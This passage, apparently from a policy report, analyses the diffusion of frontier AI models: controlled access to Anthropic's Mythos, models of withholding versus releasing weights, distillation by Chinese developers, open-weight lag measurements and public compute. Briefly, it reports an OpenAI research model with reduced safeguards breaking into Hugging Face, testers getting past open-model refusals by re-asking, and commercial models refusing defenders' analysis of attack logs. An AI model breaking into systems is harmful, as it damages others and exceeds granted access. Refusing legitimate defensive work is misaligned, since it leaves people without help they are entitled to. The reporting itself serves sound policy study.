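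Glasswing follows the advice on hacking fairly closely, since banks, software companies and competing cloud providers all received the model. But Anthropic controlled both the list of recipients and the monitoring. One objection is that a private company decided whose systems mattered enough to protect, using its own criteria, and that a hospital it left out had nobody to appeal to. Three of the 11 launch partners (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also sell access to Anthropic's models. They run so much of the world's software that any sensible list would include them, but outsiders can't tell how much commercial ties affected less obvious choices.

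Anthropic seems to accept part of this objection. Its launch announcement suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might be best placed to do such work in the medium term. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants public standards to replace what he calls a "fragmented system of private governance".

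The June order suggests that handing the choice to a government wouldn't be enough. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the department's concern, so the company had to infer the reason from conversations. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would answer much of the objection, whether a company, an agency or an independent body made the choice.

### Whom a delay holds back

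Withholding a model helps only if it delays the right people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model on this point and compares four policies:

- **Controlled access.** The developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- **Defender-first window.** Selected defenders get access for a period *τ*, after which the developer publishes the weights with safeguards.
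- **Safeguarded open weights.** The developer publishes at once a model trained to refuse harmful requests.
- **Minimally restricted open weights.** The developer publishes at once with few safeguards.

By these definitions Glasswing has so far been controlled access, because Anthropic hasn't published the weights of any Mythos model.

The policies affect three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, training on a hosted model's answers or using a foreign model. Opportunists attack only when the tools are cheap and easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, often with little money.

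While the developer withholds the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a rate of *λ* per year. At a rate of 0.95, a group without a substitute has about a 1.8% chance (0.95/52) of finding one in any given week, no matter how long it has been looking. The chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*), and the average wait is 1/*λ* years.

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months for a substitute. After one year, 61% of these adversaries and 50% of defenders would have one. Immediate release would have given everyone in both groups the model, raising access by 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. By this measure, withholding the model sets defenders back more than the adversaries it is aimed at.

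But opportunists gain the most from release, nearly 100 percentage points, because they had almost no chance of a substitute. Suppose the model does as much good in a defender's hands as it does harm in a sophisticated adversary's, and that the groups count equally. Before counting opportunists, the added good exceeds the added harm by 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. Release therefore does more good than harm only if the model does less than about 11% as much harm in an opportunist's hands as in a sophisticated adversary's. This calculation leaves out the other benefits of release, such as privacy and competition, and the fact that it can't be undone.

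The defenders' advantage also depends on how useful the model is to each side. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model. Release therefore helps the adversaries more.

### The chance that defenders finish in time

Access to a model protects nobody until defenders have found the flaws, written fixes and installed them. Suppose they finish at rate *μ* per year. A window gives them a head start only if they finish before adversaries get a substitute and before the window closes.

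The probability density of finishing at time *t* is *μ*e^(−*μt*), and the chance that adversaries still lack a substitute at that moment is e^(−*λt*). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

∫₀^*τ* *μ*e^(−*μt*) × e^(−*λt*) d*t* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The first factor is the defenders' chance of winning a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

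At Commey's baseline *μ* is 2.5, so defenders need an average of just under five months. With *λ* at 0.95 and a six-month window, the chance is

2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45 × 0.5)) = 0.725 × 0.822 = 0.60

Extending the window from six months to a year raises the defenders' chance from 60% to 70%, and a window that never closed would raise it only to 72%. Doubling the defenders' speed while keeping the window at six months would raise it to 80%. A developer that wants to protect people may therefore do better to pay for repairs than to withhold the model for longer. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast (*μ* = 0.5, *λ* = 4), a one-year window gives defenders an 11% chance, and extra time adds almost nothing.

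### When release beats control

Faster copying by adversaries strengthens the case for release, because it leaves less harm for control to prevent. Commey shows that there is at most one rate, *λ*\*, at which the better choice switches from controlled access to release. In the simplest version of the model,

*λ*\* = *ρ* × *θ*/(1 − *θ*)

where *ρ* is the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later years. To get *θ*, take the net cost of release compared with control if adversaries could never find a substitute, then divide it by the harm they would do if they had the model from the start.

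Suppose release would cost society $100 billion more than control if adversaries had no other source, and adversaries with immediate access would do $125 billion of harm. Then *θ* is 0.8. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, *λ*\* is 0.35 × 0.8/0.2, or 1.4 a year. Control is better if adversaries typically need more than about nine months to find a substitute; otherwise release is better. If release would enable enough opportunists, *θ* exceeds 1 and control is better however quickly adversaries find a substitute. If release has large enough other benefits, *θ* is negative and release is always better.

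A fuller simulation assigns values to benefits, misuse and irreversible losses. Under its baseline assumptions, the best policy is a defenders-first window of 1.72 years followed by release with safeguards. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, controlled access is well behind, and releasing weights with minimal restrictions ranks last. The final months of the window add little to the defenders' head start, but they improve the result in the model by postponing opportunistic misuse and the losses from an irreversible release. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation because the simulation allowed at most two years and the best length was close to that limit.

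Commey then ran 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. How often each policy won depended heavily on the ranges he allowed:

| Policy | Share of cases won, main ranges | Share won, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The way these shares vary with the model's assumptions is more useful than the shares themselves, which aren't probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access won 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The speed of sophisticated adversaries made less difference: controlled access won 25.3% of cases when they were slowest and 12.9% when they were fastest. A regulator using this model should therefore put at least as much effort into estimating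 how many new attackers a release would create as how soon a foreign intelligence service could copy the model.

### What the data on copying and patching suggest

Commey's rates are illustrations, and he lists the real ones among six quantities that nobody has measured. The available figures allow a rough attempt.

On copying, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The midpoint of the newer range, 5.5 months, corresponds to a *λ* of about 2.2, more than twice Commey's baseline. Adversaries who steal a model or misuse an account might be even faster, and Lambert noted that outsiders had gained access to Mythos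 during its most restricted trial.

Openwall (2026), a software security site, preserved Anthropic's patching count for 22 May, when maintainers had received 1,596 reports of flaws and fixed 97. By 2 November they had fixed another 532, but the backlog had grown from 1,499 to 4,458. If it grew steadily, it averaged about 2,980 flaws over those 164 days. Maintainers were therefore fixing about 0.4 of the average backlog per year, which implies an average wait of two and a half years.

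That may be too pessimistic, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it and can reasonably leave minor ones for later. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure probably covers only flaws that already had a patch, which leaves out the slow cases. The true rate for important software should lie in between, and users still have to install the patches.

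The chance that defenders finish first varies enormously across this range:

| Average time to repair | Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | Six-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (Commey's baseline) | 12.6 months (Commey's baseline) | 60% | 70% |
| 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 48% | 53% |
| 30 months (open-source backlog) | 5.5 months | 11% | 14% |
| 2 weeks | 5.5 months | 92% | 92% |

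A defender-first window seems well worth having for a company like Mozilla, which can fix its own product and send updates to its users. It may achieve little for software that depends on a few overworked volunteers, unless someone also pays for the fixes.

The formula assumes that adversaries are equally likely to succeed every week, including the first. If they mostly wait for an open-weight model that reliably arrives after 5.5 months, defenders with Commey's baseline speed have a 68% chance of finishing first in a one-year window, compared with 53% in the table. So the formula may undervalue a window when theft is rare.

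Open-weight models cause a bigger problem for the rest of Commey's argument. He assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but a new open-weight model reaches adversaries, defenders and opportunists on the same day. Sophisticated adversaries may still use it sooner because they have the chips and staff, but opportunists would no longer have a substitution rate near zero. If a comparable open model arrives within half a year, withholding the original protects people from opportunists for about half a year, and publishing it after that adds little danger or benefit for anyone. The case for a window would then depend on how much defenders can repair in those few months. In June, Anthropic expected a slightly longer gap, saying that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

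Safeguards on hosted models can also slow the defenders they are meant to help. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. According to Commey, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. A vetted defender with an account like those in Glasswing would have had a better chance of getting an answer, though one incident can't show how often safeguards block defenders.

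### What a window does for rival developers

For a rival developer, a defender-first window is mostly extra delay. The leader can use the new model in its own research throughout, while the rival waits for *τ* to pass. At the newer of METR's two rates, the length of task that models can complete grows about 1.5-fold in nine weeks, the time between the Mythos Preview announcement and the release of Fable 5. Over the 1.72-year delay that performed best in Commey's simulation, it would grow about 60-fold, so a model released that late would be of little use to a competitor.

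Commey's model doesn't treat competitors as a separate category. He lists a "well-funded competitor" alongside state agencies and criminal groups as actors who can get around restrictions, and he counts competition among the general benefits of release. That may be reasonable in a paper about security, but anyone designing a diffusion remedy has to distinguish vetted competitors from criminal groups.

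Google, an Anthropic competitor, was a launch partner, but it received Mythos Preview for defensive security work, which does little for the next version of Gemini. Forethought's advice would include rivals in a similar way, since AI companies are among the critical systems that need protection. OpenAI wasn't a launch partner, but on 4 June *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) mentioned OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber alongside Mythos. This suggests that at least one rival was close behind within two months, without access to Anthropic's model.

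The split between Fable and Mythos offers a way to protect defenders while delaying rivals less. A rival wants help with code and experiments far more than it wants hacking skills. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and they scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, so a rival that used Fable, the filtered public version, for such work would lose very little. Lawmakers could set a short deadline for offering Fable to rivals and a much longer one for offering the hacking skills. This works only while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the deadline would again have to run from first internal use.

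The longer window would also need a firm end date. Commey recommends tying windows to milestones, such as tested patches and the amount of important software they cover, which makes sense for safety. But the backlog of flaws reported by Anthropic has been growing by about 550 a month. At that rate, a window that lasted until maintainers cleared the backlog would never end, and the leader could lengthen it simply by finding more flaws.

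## Distillation and open-weight followers: diffusion that no one ordered

Commey assumes that adversaries who can't get a withheld model will eventually find a substitute. Rival developers look for substitutes too. In 2025 and 2026 no law made the leading American labs share their models, yet several Chinese companies stayed within months of them and let anyone download the weights of many of their own models. This makes the period a natural experiment in what happens without a diffusion remedy, though a rough one, because American chip controls held these companies back while published research helped them. Much of the argument about how they kept up concerns distillation.

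### What a follower can learn from answers

To distil a stronger model (the teacher), a follower sends it questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. In the original technique, the student also learns the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Providers of hosted models rarely share these probabilities, so followers mostly train on the finished text.

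AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A follower pays for each answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

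Distillation transfers some skills much better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its answers. On a mathematics test, R1 scored 97.3%, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9%. On a test of difficult science questions, the same three models scored 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8%. A small model can apparently learn a way of solving problems, but it has less room for knowledge.

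The teacher's answers also don't reveal how its developer built it. Even downloadable weights don't show that, as the computer scientist James Landay argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). A follower still needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on. The student typically also needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of problems.

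Copying can bring a follower close to the leader, but overtaking the leader takes new ideas or more compute. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Distillation therefore helps make a lead contestable only indirectly, by bringing a rival close enough that its own ideas could put it ahead.

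### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the newest measurement, takes the score of each major open-weight model and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since. The measured lag therefore depends a lot on the day chosen.

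Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This test is generous to the followers, since an open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of resampled results. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

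Two governments have tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, with different results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put it about eight months behind the frontier across several fields. Britain's AISI found it comparable on short hacking tasks to a closed model released five months earlier, but worse on long simulated attacks.

| Measured by | What they compared | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
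| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Same | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, several fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Leading open and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Raschka | Best open and closed models, one combined index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

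These figures show no clear trend. Epoch's average rose by a month, while AISI's gap in hacking skills narrowed from its 2025 level. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* argues that the gap moves in cycles. A leading lab jumps ahead with a new approach, such as reasoning models, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. If so, an average over several years understates the lead at the start of a cycle, when it is longest.

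Public benchmarks probably understate the gap, because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. These comparisons also exclude the leaders' unreleased models.

The tests may also understate how useful the followers' models are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and comparisons of skill leave out price. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For a company with a lot of routine work and a fixed budget, the cheaper model may be the better one.

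All the lags in the table measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous scaling01, distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two differ when the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader passed the follower's current level three months ago and has gained six points since. If the follower gains one point a month, it is three months behind by the first measure and six months behind by the second.

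At the older of METR's two rates, a three-month lag means that the leader's models can complete tasks about 1.35 times as long as the follower's can. At the newer rate, the factor is 1.8. If the private benchmarks are more accurate and the lag is nine months, the factor at the newer rate is six.

### The September advisory and the Chinese reply

In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American AI, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar complaints. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), says these companies had extracted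 billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The agencies describe an organised effort to get around the labs' restrictions. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another supplier when one blocked them. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

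The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of the dates conflict. Two of the listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, and most of the 12 appeared after the original R1. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have listed the right models but misdated the distillation.

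They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the government's own June order, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July. Its answers could have helped with the last stages of training, but hardly with the long first stage. This is a reason to treat "critical core" as a judgment rather than a measurement, though it doesn't refute the accusation.

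Distillation isn't illegal in itself, so the clearest violation is a breach of the labs' contract terms. OpenAI's terms allow some exceptions, and Anthropic can give permission. The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts and to share intelligence with each other and with cloud providers. They also suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it.

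The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments.

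### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said distillation was just one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design, though both sides have an obvious interest in their answer.

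In a more independent estimate, Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation lets a follower approach the leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to 2.5-fold. That is a large effect, but the follower still has to make up the rest with its own work or other people's published ideas.

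Followers can do a lot without training on a stronger model's answers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. But leaders also benefit when ideas spread this way, because they can read followers' papers and hire their researchers. A leader has much less to gain from distilling a weaker model, so distillation favours followers in a way that the ordinary spread of ideas doesn't.

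Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. A growing lag may be a better test of how much distillation matters, but it will be hard to separate the crackdown's effect from that of the tighter limits on chip sales that Washington announced the same month.

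### Leaving the bans unenforced

A government that wanted to keep leads short could leave AI developers to police distillation themselves. It would issue no advisories, make no diplomatic complaints and bring no prosecutions over distillation alone. It could go further and void the contract terms that forbid distillation, as California does with most non-compete agreements. The two kinds of term are fairly similar, because both stop a competitor from using what it could otherwise learn through an ordinary transaction.

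Voiding the terms would be faster than any remedy that depends on a court or regulator. A follower could start learning from a model on the day of its release, whereas Google's competitors had to wait at least 68 months after the complaint for search data. No agency would have to set a price or inspect a data centre. The constitutional risk also looks smaller than for an order to hand over weights, since the developer gives up only answers that it chose to sell. Applying the change to existing contracts, however, would invite a stronger legal challenge.

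Who benefits depends on which version the government chooses. If it only stops helping, companies beyond the reach of American courts benefit most, because a rival with American assets will probably still obey its contracts. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, about three months more than Kimi. That difference could have many causes, but respecting a ban that Moonshot allegedly ignores puts Amazon at a disadvantage. Voiding the terms would remove this disadvantage for rivals that follow the rules.

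Either version would reverse current American policy. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) notes that US companies want Washington to regulate Chinese distillation, and the September advisory already gives them some of that help.

Without relying on the law, developers could also close accounts, degrade a model's answers, or hide its step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model. Voiding a contract term would not prevent this, so lawmakers would have to require developers to serve their competitors, and the remedy would then need a regulator after all.

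A compromise is to enforce the ban on distillation for a limited time, say six months after a model's release. At present this would change little for the best followers, which by most measures are already less than six months behind, but it would help them catch up if they fell further behind.

### Free-riding and lost safeguards

The obvious objection is that followers pay almost nothing towards the leader's costs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $2 million at an assumed $20 per million tokens. The leader may have spent $1 billion on the training run and much more on research. Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens, or $80,000 at the same price.

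The low price also makes followers look more efficient than they are. The security agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. Goldstein and Salib used roughly that figure to show how cheaply a rival can follow, but the cost may be low partly because the rival can distill a leader's models.

Lawmakers could let developers charge more for training use but not forbid it. At 50 times the ordinary price, 100 billion tokens would bring in $100 million. But a follower would have a strong incentive to describe its purchases as ordinary use, so the developer would need the same detection methods it now needs to enforce a ban.

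Followers' cheap models take business from the leaders because most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But OpenRouter's rankings overstate the shift, since most Claude users don't get it there.

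The loss of safeguards is a more serious objection than the loss of revenue. A leader that monitors its own model's users can't monitor people who use a student model trained on its answers. When AISI tested open-weight models on hacking, the models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that researchers linked to China's military have trained systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

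A company can distill a model without publishing the result, and most of the irreversible danger comes from publishing. Lawmakers could therefore void contract terms that ban distillation only for rivals that keep the distilled model on their own servers or pass an independent safety test before releasing its weights. American and European companies would probably accept these conditions in return for legal certainty, but companies that already ignore the contract terms would ignore the conditions too.

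The leader keeps some control over what followers can learn. If the public version of its model refuses to write attack code, followers get no attack code from it to train on. This is only a partial defence, because improving a student model's programming also improves its ability to hack.

### If the leader stops selling its best model

A follower needs access to a model to distil it. Epoch AI points out that the leaders could keep their most powerful models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

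Suppose a follower matches each model about two months after its release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. If the leader holds every model for six months before releasing it, the follower is eight months behind, although a comparison of released models would still show a two-month gap. At the newer of METR's rates, the leader's researchers would be working with models that can complete tasks nearly five times as long as those the follower's models can complete.

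Today's developers have good reasons to release their best models promptly. They need the revenue to pay for chips, and a lab that holds back its best model may lose customers to a competitor. These pressures weaken if one developer gets well ahead, because its second-best model may then be enough to win most customers.

The leader could even use distillation to make that second-best model, keeping the teacher for its own research and selling a smaller student. OpenAI's mini models show that this can work commercially. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini versions do considerably worse on some benchmarks. Followers could learn only from the student, and the leader would keep most of its sales.

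Leaving distillation bans unenforced would make this strategy more attractive, because each release would do more to train competitors' models. Non-enforcement therefore works best while several developers are closely matched and need to sell their best models, and least well when one developer is far ahead.

### What the investment boom shows

Investment in AI rose sharply while open-weight models were only three or four months behind the frontier, which suggests that short leads don't destroy the incentive to invest. Bogaart and colleagues reported in June 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023. In November, Stanford HAI put AI investment above $1 trillion.

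This is good evidence against the strongest version of the incentive argument, that nobody will build a frontier model without a long period of exclusivity. The hypothetical $1 billion model from earlier would earn only about $400 million in its first three months, so nobody would build it if followers then took all the remaining profit. But real developers keep selling after followers arrive, partly because a distilled copy is usually worse than the original and partly because demand for AI has been growing much faster than the supply of chips to run it.

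The boom is much weaker evidence of what would happen if developers had to hand over their weights. A rival would then have the same model, not an approximation that does well on public tests, and could compete for the customers who now pay extra for the best. Much of the money has also gone into data centres, which hold their value whichever model wins, because a cloud company can rent its chips to someone running Kimi as easily as to someone running Claude. Research spending is more at risk, and capital spending totals don't include most of it.

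Investors may also be betting that leads will get longer. An investor who expects AI to automate AI research might accept years of losses for a chance to own the company that pulls far ahead. A credible promise to keep leads short would make that bet less valuable, but how much less can't be judged from investment made before any such promise.

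## Shared compute and jointly held models

A follower that distils a leader's model still needs chips to train and run its own model. A government could supply the chips, or join other governments in building a model that they all hold. A leading state could also put copies of its model on other states' chips. Most of these remedies take less from the leader than an order to hand over weights would, so they raise fewer legal problems, but they cost taxpayers much more.

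### American public compute beside OpenAI's

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers computing power, data and models contributed by government agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private-sector partners so far. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF began turning the pilot into a lasting programme by funding an operations centre with $35 million over five years. That money can pay only for operations, management and coordination, not chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

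One large new source of chips is Horizon, a supercomputer run by the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). Its 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors were running by July 2026, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). TACC rates the machine at 20 exaflops, or 20 billion billion calculations a second, at the precision common in AI training. That rating probably assumes a shortcut, skipping zeros, that most training can't use. Without it, Horizon matches about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for comparing AI compute.

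*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, around 170 times Horizon's capacity. About half of OpenAI's compute served customers in 2025, and the rest, which went to research and training, was still 87 times Horizon's capacity. The gap is probably wider now, because OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the two previous years.

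Horizon could perform the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations used to train GPT-4 in about two months if it did nothing else. But it serves scientists of every kind. If 800 projects shared it equally, each would get the equivalent of 12 H100s.

The budgets differ just as much. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. NSF is giving Horizon $72 million in fiscal year 2026, according to The Daily Texan (2026). NSF's whole budget, which covers most fields of science, is about $8.75 billion, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026).

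| Public spending | Amount | OpenAI's 2026 compute budget is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $7 million a year | 7,100 |
| Horizon | $72 million in fiscal 2026 | 690 |
| All of NSF | $8.75 billion in fiscal 2026 | 5.7 |

Public funding for AI may grow even as total research funding shrinks. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the White House pledged the $5 billion in July, while overall research funding was set to fall. The White House's 2027 budget request would cut NSF by nearly 55% but includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to R&D World. Congress largely rejected similar cuts the year before.

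NAIRR can train researchers and let them study AI outside the leading companies, but it wouldn't produce a rival to OpenAI and isn't meant to. The nearest thing to a public model developer is a project at the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, which together would pay for about 27 hours of OpenAI's computing.

### A research commons

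In July 2026, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposed a much larger effort in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He wants a research commons that would bring together scientists from many institutions and give them frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He worries that researchers can now reach the frontier only with a few companies' permission. As an example, he cites a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected.

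Konwinski doesn't say how much the commons would cost, but he accepts that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest labs. A commons with a tenth of OpenAI's compute budget would need $5 billion a year, more than half of NSF's total spending. He hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards designs that richer labs overlook. DeepSeek gives this some support because it got close to the frontier cheaply, though it may have done so partly by distilling American models.

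An open commons would also help the leader, because it would publish its discoveries and the leading labs could apply them with perhaps ten times as many chips. The commons seems better suited to testing the labs' safety claims and keeping expertise outside the labs than to displacing the leader.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union is planning on a larger scale. In July 2026 it invited companies to bid to build up to seven AI gigafactories, large data centres for training and running advanced models. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, puts public funding at up to €10 billion and expected private investment at another €20 billion. Governments will buy computing time from the winners, which guarantees them a customer from the start.

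The call sizes each site relative to Europe's most powerful existing AI factory, which has 25,000 advanced processors, according to Agence Europe. Up to four sites must eventually have at least three times that number, and up to three larger sites must have at least four times. If all seven go ahead, Europe will get at least 600,000 processors. If those are as powerful as Horizon's chips, they will equal 1.5 million H100s, slightly fewer than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

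But the gigafactories will arrive years later. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gives the winners, who will be selected in early 2027, up to 18 months to start operating. Most of the public money will come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. In November the organisers already had to extend the deadline for the smaller sites to February 2027 because some countries hadn't finished approving their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). If OpenAI's compute only doubles each year, it will reach about 14 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, nine times the gigafactories' total. Newer chips in the gigafactories would narrow that gap somewhat.

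Google's capital budget for 2026 is $195–205 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is roughly six times the public and private funding sought for the gigafactories over several years.

A European developer would also have to share the gigafactories with universities, public authorities and other companies. To challenge for the lead, it would need a large part of the capacity for months at a time, which a programme meant for start-ups and small businesses may not grant. The chips would probably be American, since the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

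### Making owners reserve chips for rivals

Public provision adds a buyer to the market for chips. A government could instead order the companies that own chips to reserve some for their competitors. Neither NAIRR, which relies on voluntary contributions, nor the gigafactories, which rely on contracts, does this, and no detailed proposal for such an order seems to have become prominent. The closest American power is the Defense Production Act. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the Act lets the government move its own orders to the front of the queue, which doesn't help a company's rivals.

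Cable television offers a precedent. Since 1984, American law has required large cable operators to set aside 10–15% of their channels for programmers they don't own. Few programmers have used these channels, partly because of the price.

For AI, a reservation would be much faster than building data centres because the machines are already running. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A tenth of Google's share would equal 50 Horizons.

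Suppose a leader has 1.6 million chips and a rival has 200,000, a ratio of eight to one. An order that moves a tenth of the leader's chips to the rival cuts the ratio to four to one. If the government instead bought the rival the same 160,000 chips, the ratio would be 4.4 to one. The rival's gain therefore narrows the ratio much more than the leader's loss does, and an order makes most sense when there are no spare chips to buy.

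An order to share compute would be awkward to apply because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. An order to cloud companies might take capacity from the customers with the weakest contracts, who could well be small. The government would probably have to pay market rent, since taking over part of a data centre looks more like taking a farmer's raisins, which requires compensation, than attaching a condition to a pesticide permit, which may not. But at market rent, a rival might do as well to lease chips in the ordinary way.

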